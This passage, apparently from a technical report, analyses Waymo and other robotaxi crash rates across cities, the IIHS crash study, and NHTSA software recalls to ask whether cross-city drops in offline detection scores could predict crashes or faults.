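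An offline drop could help the assessor choose θ. An operator could measure the drop for the same software in every city where it already runs a safe service. If Denver's drop is within the range of those cities, the drop gives no reason to treat Denver differently. If it is much larger, the earlier cities are a weaker guide to Denver, and the assessor might lower θ from 90% to 50%. That would raise the distance the cars must drive without an injury crash from 240,000 to 950,000 miles. Nobody has published a rule for how far a given drop should lower θ, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of θ can change the required distance.

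Using mAP for this would be risky because it combines missed objects and false detections in one score. Salako and Muhammad studied a similar problem in software that decides whether a car needs to intervene. They found that records which don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. An operator should at least report the two kinds of error separately for each city. A small drop in accuracy is also a poor reason to raise θ, since the test set may lack the rarest dangers.

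## Crash rates of robotaxi fleets in cities they entered later

A fleet's crash record after launch can eventually show whether it has serious crashes more often in a new city, which test miles before launch cannot. According to IIHS, Waymo began public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, Austin (at first on a small scale) in 2024, and Atlanta after that. If the cars' driving got as much worse in a new city as research models' performance does, the later cities should have clearly higher crash rates than Phoenix.

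### Waymo's injury crashes in five cities

The table covers the 271.3 million rider-only miles that Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026. Rates are injury crashes per million miles. The crash counts and 95% intervals are calculated from the published rates and miles.

| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Waymo's rate | 95% interval | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
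| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.74 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.50–0.87 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 0.66–1.12 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.26–0.93 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.33–1.67 | 6.44 | 87% |

In every city, even the top of the interval is well below the human rate. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the cities it entered later, but much weaker evidence that they drive as well there as in Phoenix. Seven crashes are too few to rule out that the cars have twice as many injury crashes per mile in Atlanta as in Phoenix.

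The differences between the five cities may also be due to chance. If the true rate were the same in every city, differences at least this large would occur about 18% of the time, according to a chi-square test. The gap between Los Angeles and Phoenix would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison, but it is one of ten possible pairs. The cities also rank differently when compared by crashes in which an airbag deployed. Atlanta has the second-highest rate of injury crashes but the lowest rate of airbag crashes, 0.23 per million miles, based on only two crashes.

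It is hard to test any offline score against injury crashes while the differences in risk between cities are too small to separate from chance. Even if a score predicted the cars' true risk perfectly, researchers could not confirm it from the crash data.

### The fleet's own rate and the percentage reduction

A fleet's own crash rate measures more directly whether its cars do worse in a new city. The percentage reduction compares that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same place. Waymo's crash rates in Los Angeles and Atlanta are similar, at 0.86 and 0.81, but the reductions are 65% and 87% because human drivers in Atlanta have 2.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Los Angeles. The two measures rank the five cities differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.2 between low crash rates and large reductions.

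Where human drivers crash often, a robotaxi fleet's crash rate can rise a lot while its percentage reduction compared with human drivers changes little. If a weaker detector added 0.3 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, Waymo's rate there would rise by 45%, from 0.67 to 0.97, but the reduction would fall only from 90% to 86%.

The fleet's own crash rate has the opposite weakness, since it also rises when the streets are harder. Comparing it with the human rate should correct for this only if the same streets are hard for both humans and the fleet. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have 1.2 times as many. Across the five cities, the rank correlation between the human rate and Waymo's is about 0.1. This may be because drunk, speeding and distracted drivers account for much of the difference in human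 crash rates between cities.

A fleet's crash rate can also change because its service area does. In an earlier edition of its safety page, Waymo gave its San Francisco rate as 0.88 and the human rate as 7.91. Waymo's rate has since fallen by 24% and the human rate by 15%. Waymo (2026) says it unified its Bay Area service area and expanded airport service in the meantime, so some of the improvement may come from a different mix of streets.

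### Serious injuries in the newest cities

Serious-injury crashes matter most but are rare. Waymo's published rates imply about three, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The other three cities had none, but how strongly that suggests safety depends on how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| City | Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate |
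|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 15% |

The Los Angeles record is convincing. The Atlanta record is weaker evidence, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious-injury crashes there about one time in seven. When Waymo first published Atlanta results in June 2026, using data through March, its fleet had driven only 5.4 million miles in the city. At the human crash rate, about 1.2 serious-injury crashes would be expected over that distance, and the chance of having none would be 30%. Waymo called Atlanta "a clear illustration" of its consistent safety, which the injury and airbag figures support far better than the serious-injury figure does.

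### The IIHS study

Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations. The most detailed independent evaluation by city is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint. It uses the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers merged duplicates and removed events such as crashes on private property. They then read the remaining descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not.

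They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars without a human driver. The intervals in this table are again calculated from the counts.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Crashes | Waymo's rate | 95% interval | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 0.75–1.56 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 1.01–2.30 | 2.40 | −35% |
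| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 0.43–2.53 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.555 | 2 | 3.60 | 0.44–13.0 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.64 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure looks like a failed transfer, but it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more, 55% above it. (The preprint gives the difference as 3% and the IIHS press release as 4%. Before rounding, it is 3.6%.)

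The overall reduction of 68% is more robust. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes it to 67%, even though Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS reports 35% fewer. In Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer and IIHS reports 4% more. The Austin figures differ mainly because they cover different periods, with Waymo's including 38 times as many miles.

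In San Francisco, part of the difference comes from minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a reduction of 76% there, similar to the 82% in Phoenix and 78% in Los Angeles, although the San Francisco figure is based on five Waymo crashes. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that California police data systematically miss crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. The IIHS data fit this explanation, since injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, though Arizona also requires reports at a lower level of damage.

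The other part comes from the human rate used for comparison. These are the two sets of human injury-crash rates per million miles:

| City | IIHS | Waymo | Waymo's figure divided by IIHS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 6.71 | 5.2 |

Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the police figures by 1 / (1 − 0.32), or about 1.47. IIHS does not adjust the human rate for unreported crashes. Waymo's adjustment is enough to explain the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it leaves a factor of about 3.6 unexplained.

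Most of that factor probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights the human rate towards the places where its cars drive most. Applying Waymo's correction to the IIHS rate but keeping the wider area gives a human rate of 1.88, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is then 64% lower instead of 90%.

Waymo's weighting is better for judging its current service, because dense streets are harder to drive than suburban ones. But the percentage reduction then depends on how well the weighting and the correction for underreporting fit each city, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between localities. The fleet's own crash rate depends on neither, which is another reason to prefer it when looking for a loss of safety in a new city.

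### Crashes that the car's own errors did not cause

Software errors also have little effect on total crash rates, because other drivers cause most of a robotaxi's crashes. Teoh and colleagues considered the Waymo car the likely or possible main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo car struck the other vehicle twice and was struck 13 times.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern across the US operators. Jang used a language model to sort the federal crash reports into the categories used in a national sample of human crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1, since every such crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck. Jang calculated the ratio for automated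 cars from the reports' structured fields because the language model's labels tended to follow the operator's account of who hit whom.

Suppose the software contributes to 10 in 64 of Waymo's injury crashes, and that the rate of these crashes doubles in a new city. The total injury crash rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.78 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the fleet would need to drive about 500 million miles in the new city, nearly twice what Waymo had driven across all five cities.

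Counting only crashes to which the software contributed would help a great deal, because their rate would double from about 0.10 to 0.21, and roughly 95 million miles would be enough to detect the increase. That is still slightly more than Waymo has driven in Phoenix, its busiest city. Someone would also have to judge the cause of each crash consistently across cities.

### Whether good crash rates make offline drops irrelevant

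Research detectors score much lower in cities they weren't trained on, yet Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all five cities for which it has published data. The drops may have been small for Waymo's own software, because the company can train it on recordings from earlier cities and from test drives in the new one. Its crash record therefore doesn't show that offline drops are irrelevant to safety.

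An operator's launch decisions can also hide a relation between offline scores and crashes. If a company delayed each launch until the detection score in the new city was within 2% of the score at home, every city in its crash data would have a small drop and perhaps a low crash rate. An analyst would find no correlation between score drops and crash rates, even if launching with a 30% drop would have caused many more crashes. Waymo decides which cities to enter and when to open the service to everyone, as it did in Dallas in August 2026. If offline scores influence these decisions, its crash data could have the same problem.

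Better software further complicates the comparison. Waymo's figures pool all software releases, so the Phoenix rate includes miles from years before the service reached Austin or Atlanta. If the software has improved, later cities look better than they would in a comparison of the same release. The IIHS data allow a rough comparison within a single year, 2024:

| City | Crashes in 2024 | Miles in 2024 (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
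|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 20 | 20.9 | 0.96 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.0 | 1.19 |
| San Francisco | 19 | 13.5 | 1.41 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 |

Phoenix, the first city, has the lowest crash rate, which fits with the cars doing somewhat worse elsewhere. However, the differences could easily be due to chance. At the average rate of the other three cities, Austin had a 13% chance of two or more crashes. The comparison also doesn't adjust for streets that may be harder to drive in some cities.

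Injury rates also depend on how often the cars carry passengers. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. In a set of driverless crashes that Jang examined, someone was injured in 44% of the crashes with occupied cars and 14% of those with empty cars. Occupancy accounted for about 42% of the difference between automated and human crashes in the share that involved an injury. At those injury rates, if cars were occupied in 50% of crashes in an established city and 30% in a new one, the new city would have about 20% fewer injury crashes with the same overall crash rate. Crashes in which an airbag deployed are a useful check because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

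Waymo's comparison covers surface streets only, so it cannot show whether a loss of detection range matters on freeways.

Waymo also supplies the mileage figures, while federal rules require the crash reports. A mileage error large enough to reverse the main result is implausible, because Waymo would have to have overstated its Los Angeles miles by a factor of 2.9 for its injury rate there to equal the human rate. But much smaller errors could change how the cities rank.

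The complete system and the launch process kept injury crashes below the human rate in the later cities, whatever weaknesses the software had when it arrived. This is evidence against using a research model's drop in accuracy between cities to forecast robotaxi crashes. It does not show that the same system would be safe if its own scores fell by a third.

### Predicting a city's crash rate from other cities

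*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) tries to predict how a fleet's crash rate changes from city to city, so that insurance prices can be set before the fleet has any local record. Jang measured how similar cities are in their road networks, population density, commuting and human crashes. The model predicts a new city's crash rate mainly from the cities that resemble it, and does not use detection scores.

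Jang analyzed 648 reported Waymo crashes of any severity in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026. The study left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from those in the other three. The models that used similarity between cities did no better than one that treated the cities as interchangeable.

Four cities are too few for this result to show that similarity is useless. Jang simulated fleets for which similarity did matter and found that the test would need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of favouring the learned measure over a simpler one. A test of offline scores would also be limited by the small number of cities, although it would need fewer if the scores were a strong predictor.

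There are more crashes overall than injury crashes, so counting all of them can reveal smaller differences, but the result depends heavily on how the mileage is estimated. Jang estimated miles for the study period from each city's share of all Waymo miles up to December 2025. This probably overestimates the miles in Phoenix, where the service is oldest, and underestimates those in Austin. The second row of the table instead uses each city's share of the miles driven in the first half of 2026, calculated from Waymo's totals.

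| Reported crashes per million miles | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang's mileage shares | 2.9 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| Shares from the first half of 2026 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The true values probably lie between the two rows. With the newer shares, Austin is no longer far above the other cities, and the highest rate is 1.6 times the lowest instead of 3.5 times. Waymo archives its mileage by city with each data release, so a later study could avoid most of this guesswork.

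Jang's prediction for Denver also needs caution. The median is 0.98 reported crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 3.9. This is only a third of the lowest rate among the four observed cities, although Denver is most similar to Austin and Phoenix in the model. The median is probably this low because the model attributes much of the crash rate to Waymo's main software version, which the prediction does not assume.

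A change in reporting rules also skews comparisons of all reported crashes over longer periods. Since June 16, 2025, companies no longer have to report some injury-free crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, mainly those in which another vehicle hit theirs. A city where a fleet drove most of its miles after that date will seem to have fewer minor crashes than one it entered earlier.

### Other operators and the missing test

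Robotaxi crash rates in the same city can depend heavily on the operator. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was below that of human ride-hail drivers, while the rate of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, was significantly above it. Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023. A research model's offline accuracy drop in San Francisco would have been the same for both companies, so it could not have shown which fleet was safer. Scores from each company's own software might have, but the study does not include any.

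The crash records of the other US operators are too sparse or lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten crashes in the IIHS data that a person might have reported to the police, but their rate can't be calculated without Zoox's mileage.

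The news site Electrek put Tesla's total at 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July 2026. Human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance at the rate Waymo estimates for Austin, so even a record of no injury crashes would be weak evidence of safety. The federal reports also exclude fleets abroad, such as Baidu's in China, so we can't use them to check whether crash rates carry over between Chinese cities.

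Neither Waymo's safety page nor any of these crash studies reports detection or forecasting scores by city for the system that drove the miles, so this evidence can't directly show whether drops in offline accuracy predict crashes.

To test whether drops in offline accuracy predict crash rates, an operator would need to score the same software release on recordings from each city before launch, then report that release's crashes and miles there. It could publish each score as a percentage of the home-city score to reveal less about its technology. The most important cities to include would be those where it delayed or cancelled a launch, because large accuracy drops are most likely there. Those cities would have no driverless crash rate, but the operator could report how often specialists had to prevent a collision during testing.

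## Recalls and service halts, and whether accuracy scores could have warned of them

Recall reports often show which part of a robotaxi's software failed, which city crash rates do not. When a US company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the events that revealed it and the repair. For robotaxis, the repair is usually a software update. The number of recalled vehicles includes every car that ran the faulty software, not only those that made the error.

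Each fault raises three questions: whether a move to a new city played a part, whether test sets score that kind of error, and whether comparing scores between cities would have revealed it. The companies write the reports, so the stated causes are their own view. Recalls can show faults that accuracy scores missed, but they leave out any that a score exposed in time, because the operator would have fixed those before launch. Recalls therefore can't show how often scores helped.

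### Two wrong forecasts

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix. The pickup's front wheels, now at the back, were turned to one side, so it stuck out into the next lane at an angle. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

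Waymo found that the software had wrongly forecast the pickup's motion because the two vehicles kept pointing in different directions. The company finished updating its cars on January 12, 2024, and recalled all 444 of them the next month.

Forecasting scores measure this kind of error, but averaging would have hidden this one. If the tow truck drives at 36 km/h with the pickup 15 degrees askew, and the model predicts that the pickup will move along its own axis, the forecast is almost 8 metres wrong after three seconds. In a test set with 100,000 vehicles, that one error raises the average final error by less than a tenth of a millimetre. The fault also had nothing to do with entering a new city, since Waymo has offered driverless rides in Phoenix longer than anywhere else.

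The second case began on April 8, 2025, when an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At more than 40 mph, the robotaxi could predict with too much confidence that the car would keep going, plan its path accordingly and react too late. The report doesn't describe that path, but the robotaxi may have steered towards the space it predicted the car would vacate.

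Zoox identified the 40 mph limit within two days through simulation and analysis. It returned its driverless cars to areas with slower roads but kept them off the faster Las Vegas routes until it updated the software a week later. The recall covered 270 vehicles. A late correction is harder at higher speeds. With half a second to react and firm braking, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 35 mph and 50 metres from 45 mph. The fault therefore depended more on fast roads than on Las Vegas itself, but an operator that moves from a city with slow streets to one with fast roads could first encounter it there.

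Displacement error could easily have missed this fault too. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability to the other car pulling out and 5% to its stopping, and the car stops. If the score counts only the predicted path closest to what happened, it records almost no error, because stopping was one of the predictions, even though the planner relied on the 95% prediction. To find the fault, engineers would have needed a score that penalises misplaced confidence, calculated separately for cars in driveways beside fast roads.

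### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus but then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars drove past school buses instead of waiting. The software has a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car past it to clear the way. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It told NHTSA that it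 knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians had kept working as the cars passed.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school. Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it would do so.

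Waymo repaired all affected cars between November 5 and 17. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (Transport Topics) reports that five of the 19 violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates. Some of those five cars may not have received the update yet, but that cannot explain the later violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin total had reached 24 by mid-January, with the latest violation on January 12.

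In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after the repair, and that schools in Atlanta had recorded six violations. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the investigators also want to find out what caused the later incidents. The cause given in the recall report may therefore be incomplete.

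Austin and Atlanta are among Waymo's later cities, but the stated cause of the violations is a software release that went to the whole fleet. The violations may seem to cluster in the two cities partly because their school districts documented them.

Part of the fault lay in forecasting, which is scored on test sets. But the new prediction method could have lowered the average displacement error and still caused this behaviour, because cars spend so little of their driving time waiting for school buses. Comparing the old and new releases on recordings of school-bus stops might have revealed the problem, but comparing two cities would not have, since both had the same release.

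Public test sets are poorly suited to that comparison. The ten nuScenes classes include buses, but the score doesn't depend on whether a stop arm is out. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles, the 55 miles of nuScenes driving probably include none. On nuPlan, a car that wrongly passes the bus without hitting anyone would even score higher than one that waits, because it loses no marks for collisions and makes more progress.

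### Flooded roads, smoke and a hidden police officer

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A car that enters deep water can lose control. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and used weather rules and map changes to limit where and when they could drive. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing a permanent repair.

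Those limits apparently weren't enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall report doesn't name the city where the April event happened, but the pause makes it plausible that the flooding problem is linked to newer service areas. Waymo built most of its record in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where heavy rain is less frequent than in Atlanta or Houston.

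In the April event, the car detected the water but chose the wrong response, so a better detection score would not have prevented it. Researchers found the same kind of failure in simulation, where a driving model detected a vehicle blocking the road and still drove into it. Common test sets also contain few floods. Water is not one of the nuScenes classes, and the nuPlan team left out heavy rain.

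Zoox's July 2026 recall involved software that might not detect or respond to heavy smoke, especially at emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). But detectors don't draw boxes around smoke, so mAP would not have fallen in a city with more fires.

Waymo filed another recall in November 2026 over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes the crash in May that led to it. The car recognised an officer's stop signal and stopped at the line, but vehicles crossing the junction then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car drove off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo knows of no other collision caused by this fault.

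Software that recognised the signal in every image that showed the officer would get a perfect score in an ordinary recognition test. The mistake was to drop the instruction once the officer was out of view. To catch this, a test would have to follow the whole episode and check that the car stayed where it was.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Within six months, its cars were driving into closed lanes. The table gives the main events of 2026. Waymo's recall report lists the spring events, and Kelety (2026), writing for the Associated Press, gives the dates of the first two in November.

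| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 17 | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco |
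| November 6 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

(Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the summer return in July.)

Waymo says that in the spring events the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Either fault can send a robotaxi into a closed lane. Suppose a simplified planner gives each possible path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest one. A truck is drifting towards the robotaxi, so staying in the lane has a penalty of 8. If the software doesn't recognise that cones close the next lane, it might give that lane a penalty of 3 and move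 over. If it does recognise the closure but sets the penalty for entering a closed lane at 6, it still moves over.

The June repair addressed both faults by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them more weight, and making the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also began identifying planned closures in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car inside one. Cars still entered closed lanes after these changes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight events between October 1 and November 6, and then the three on November 9. Waymo had narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on November 6, before the last three events, according to Tiền Phong.

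California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) explains that the DMV was concerned because the new events had followed earlier restrictions and repairs. The freeway ban remains in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued to serve surface streets. This was the second freeway pause of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

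Waymo had no permanent repair when it filed the freeway recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers reported on November 30 that the company was still working on one.

In its reply to the order, Waymo said that the November encounters with construction zones on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It later reported none for the 11 closed-lane events either. This is weak evidence that such events are safe. If each event had the same independent chance of a collision, 11 events without one would rule out only a chance above 24%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than that because several cars entered the same closure and faced the same conditions. Events without a collision can also frighten passengers. Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée thought they would die when their car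 sped up in a construction zone in May, with police behind it.

All 13 spring events in Waymo's recall report happened in Phoenix and the Bay Area, where Waymo had offered driverless rides for years, so a new city does not explain them. The freeway service was new. The locations don't show that freeways in a new city would be any safer, because Waymo carried freeway passengers in so few places that the fault had little chance to appear elsewhere.

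An accuracy drop between cities could not have given a warning here, because it is measured against the score in the home city, and Phoenix and the Bay Area were Waymo's home cities. Detection scores would also have covered only part of the problem. The nuScenes classes include traffic cones and barriers but not closed lanes, so a detector that finds every cone gets a perfect score for cones even if the rest of the software fails to detect that they close a lane.

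### Which faults a score could have exposed

| Case | Did a new city play a part? | Do test sets score the error? | Would a cross-city score have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | No | Yes, as a forecast | Almost certainly not, too rare |
| Zoox and the driveway | Partly, through faster roads | Yes, but often not the misplaced confidence | Only if split by speed and situation |
| School buses | Mostly documented in newer cities, but the release was fleet-wide | Only the forecasts | No |
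| Flooded roads | Possibly | No | No |
| Heavy smoke | Not stated | No | No |
| Hidden police officer | Not stated | No | No |
| Freeway construction zones | No, but the road type was new | Cones and barriers, not closures | No |

The Phoenix utility pole collision and the San Francisco power outage would add two more rows with "no" in the last column. Only the Zoox fault had a reasonable chance of showing up in a comparison between cities, and only if engineers had looked at the right subset of the data.

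Scores could still have helped if engineers had compared road types or software releases instead of cities. Training a model on surface streets and scoring it on freeways, the same method as a cross-city test, would have shown how well it handled the new road type. For the school-bus fault, comparing two software releases would have been useful.

The test must also score the right response. An operator could collect 200 recordings of stopped school buses and check whether the planner ever proposes to move before the bus driver retracts the stop arm. If the fault appeared at 1% of stops, this test would have an 87% chance of catching it. Open-loop testing works unusually well here because a car that correctly stays still remains at its recorded position.

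Real tests are still necessary, but a small set of staged stops may not reproduce the conditions that make the software drive past a stopped school bus. Waymo tested its software with Austin's school buses in December 2025, but Ekbatani reports another violation the following month.

### One flaw in thousands of cars

Waymo's cars run the same software, so a situation that misleads one car is likely to mislead others, whereas human drivers don't all make the same mistake. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day.

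Suppose seven robotaxis pass a freeway closure each night, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of driving into it. If their errors are independent, cars will enter closures about seven times in 1,000 nights, and two or more will enter on the same night only about once in 48,000 nights. Suppose instead that one closure in 1,000 has a layout that the software always misreads. Cars will still enter closures seven times in 1,000 nights on average, but all seven will do so on the same night. The crash risk per mile may be the same, but road workers will face seven cars that night instead of one.

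Detection scores also don't distinguish random errors from consistent failures on one kind of object. Suppose one detector misses 1% of cones at random, and another misses only cones of a local design, which make up 1% of the cones in the test set. Both find 99% of the cones. The first will almost never miss a whole row of 20, since it would have to make 20 separate errors, but the second will miss every row that uses the local design. A new city is likely to have such designs, so a small drop in the score could conceal a serious danger.

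Shared flaws also make safety records less informative. The calculation of how many crash-free miles an operator needs assumed that crashes happen independently. If a flaw usually affects three cars at once, 15 events provide only about as much information as five independent ones, and the true rate is more uncertain than a simple count suggests. A new release can also introduce a flaw that earlier miles could not have revealed. The school-bus fault appeared only after the August 2025 release, so Waymo's earlier record contained no evidence about it.

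The number of cars exposed to one flaw is also growing. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles over the towed pickup and, less than three years later, 4,488 over the freeway closures. But if a repair works, an operator can fix its whole fleet faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in 4,000 human drivers. Waymo updated all its driverless cars with the construction-zone repair between June 16 and 29.

### Whether rare situations dominate the risk

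Philip Koopman is among the engineers who argue that rare situations account for most of the risk. They reason that engineers soon fix the problems a fleet meets often, so the remaining danger comes from a very large number of situations that are each too rare to have come up in testing. After the San Francisco outage, Koopman questioned whether robotaxis were ready for an earthquake. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) similarly observes that Waymo's expansion keeps bringing its cars into situations for which they have no prepared response.

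Suppose there are many kinds of difficult situation, and engineers fix each kind completely the first time a car meets it. If a kind comes up f times per million miles, the chance that the fleet has not met it after m million miles is e^(−f × m). The expected rate of unfamiliar situations is then

remaining rate = Σ f × e^(−f × m), summed over all kinds.

The table compares two imaginary fleets that start with the same rate.

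| Kinds of situation | At the start, per million miles | After 1 million miles | After 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds, each met 10 times per million miles | 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10,000 kinds, each met once per 100 million miles | 100 | 99 | 37 |

The first fleet soon stops encountering surprises, while the second has made hardly any progress after a million miles, far more than California requires an operator to test. Moving to another city can add new kinds of situations. Real fleets also do worse than the formula predicts because the first repair doesn't always work, as happened with the school buses and freeway closures.

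Crash rates include rare situations as well as common ones, so if rare situations were causing many injuries, those injuries would already appear in the record. Rivers notes that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, and that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

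In the recall cases described here, the companies reported only four collisions: two with the towed pickup, one in Las Vegas and one at the junction with the police officer. None of the reported violations at school buses or entries into closed lanes led to a collision. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. It isn't yet known whether the software was at fault.

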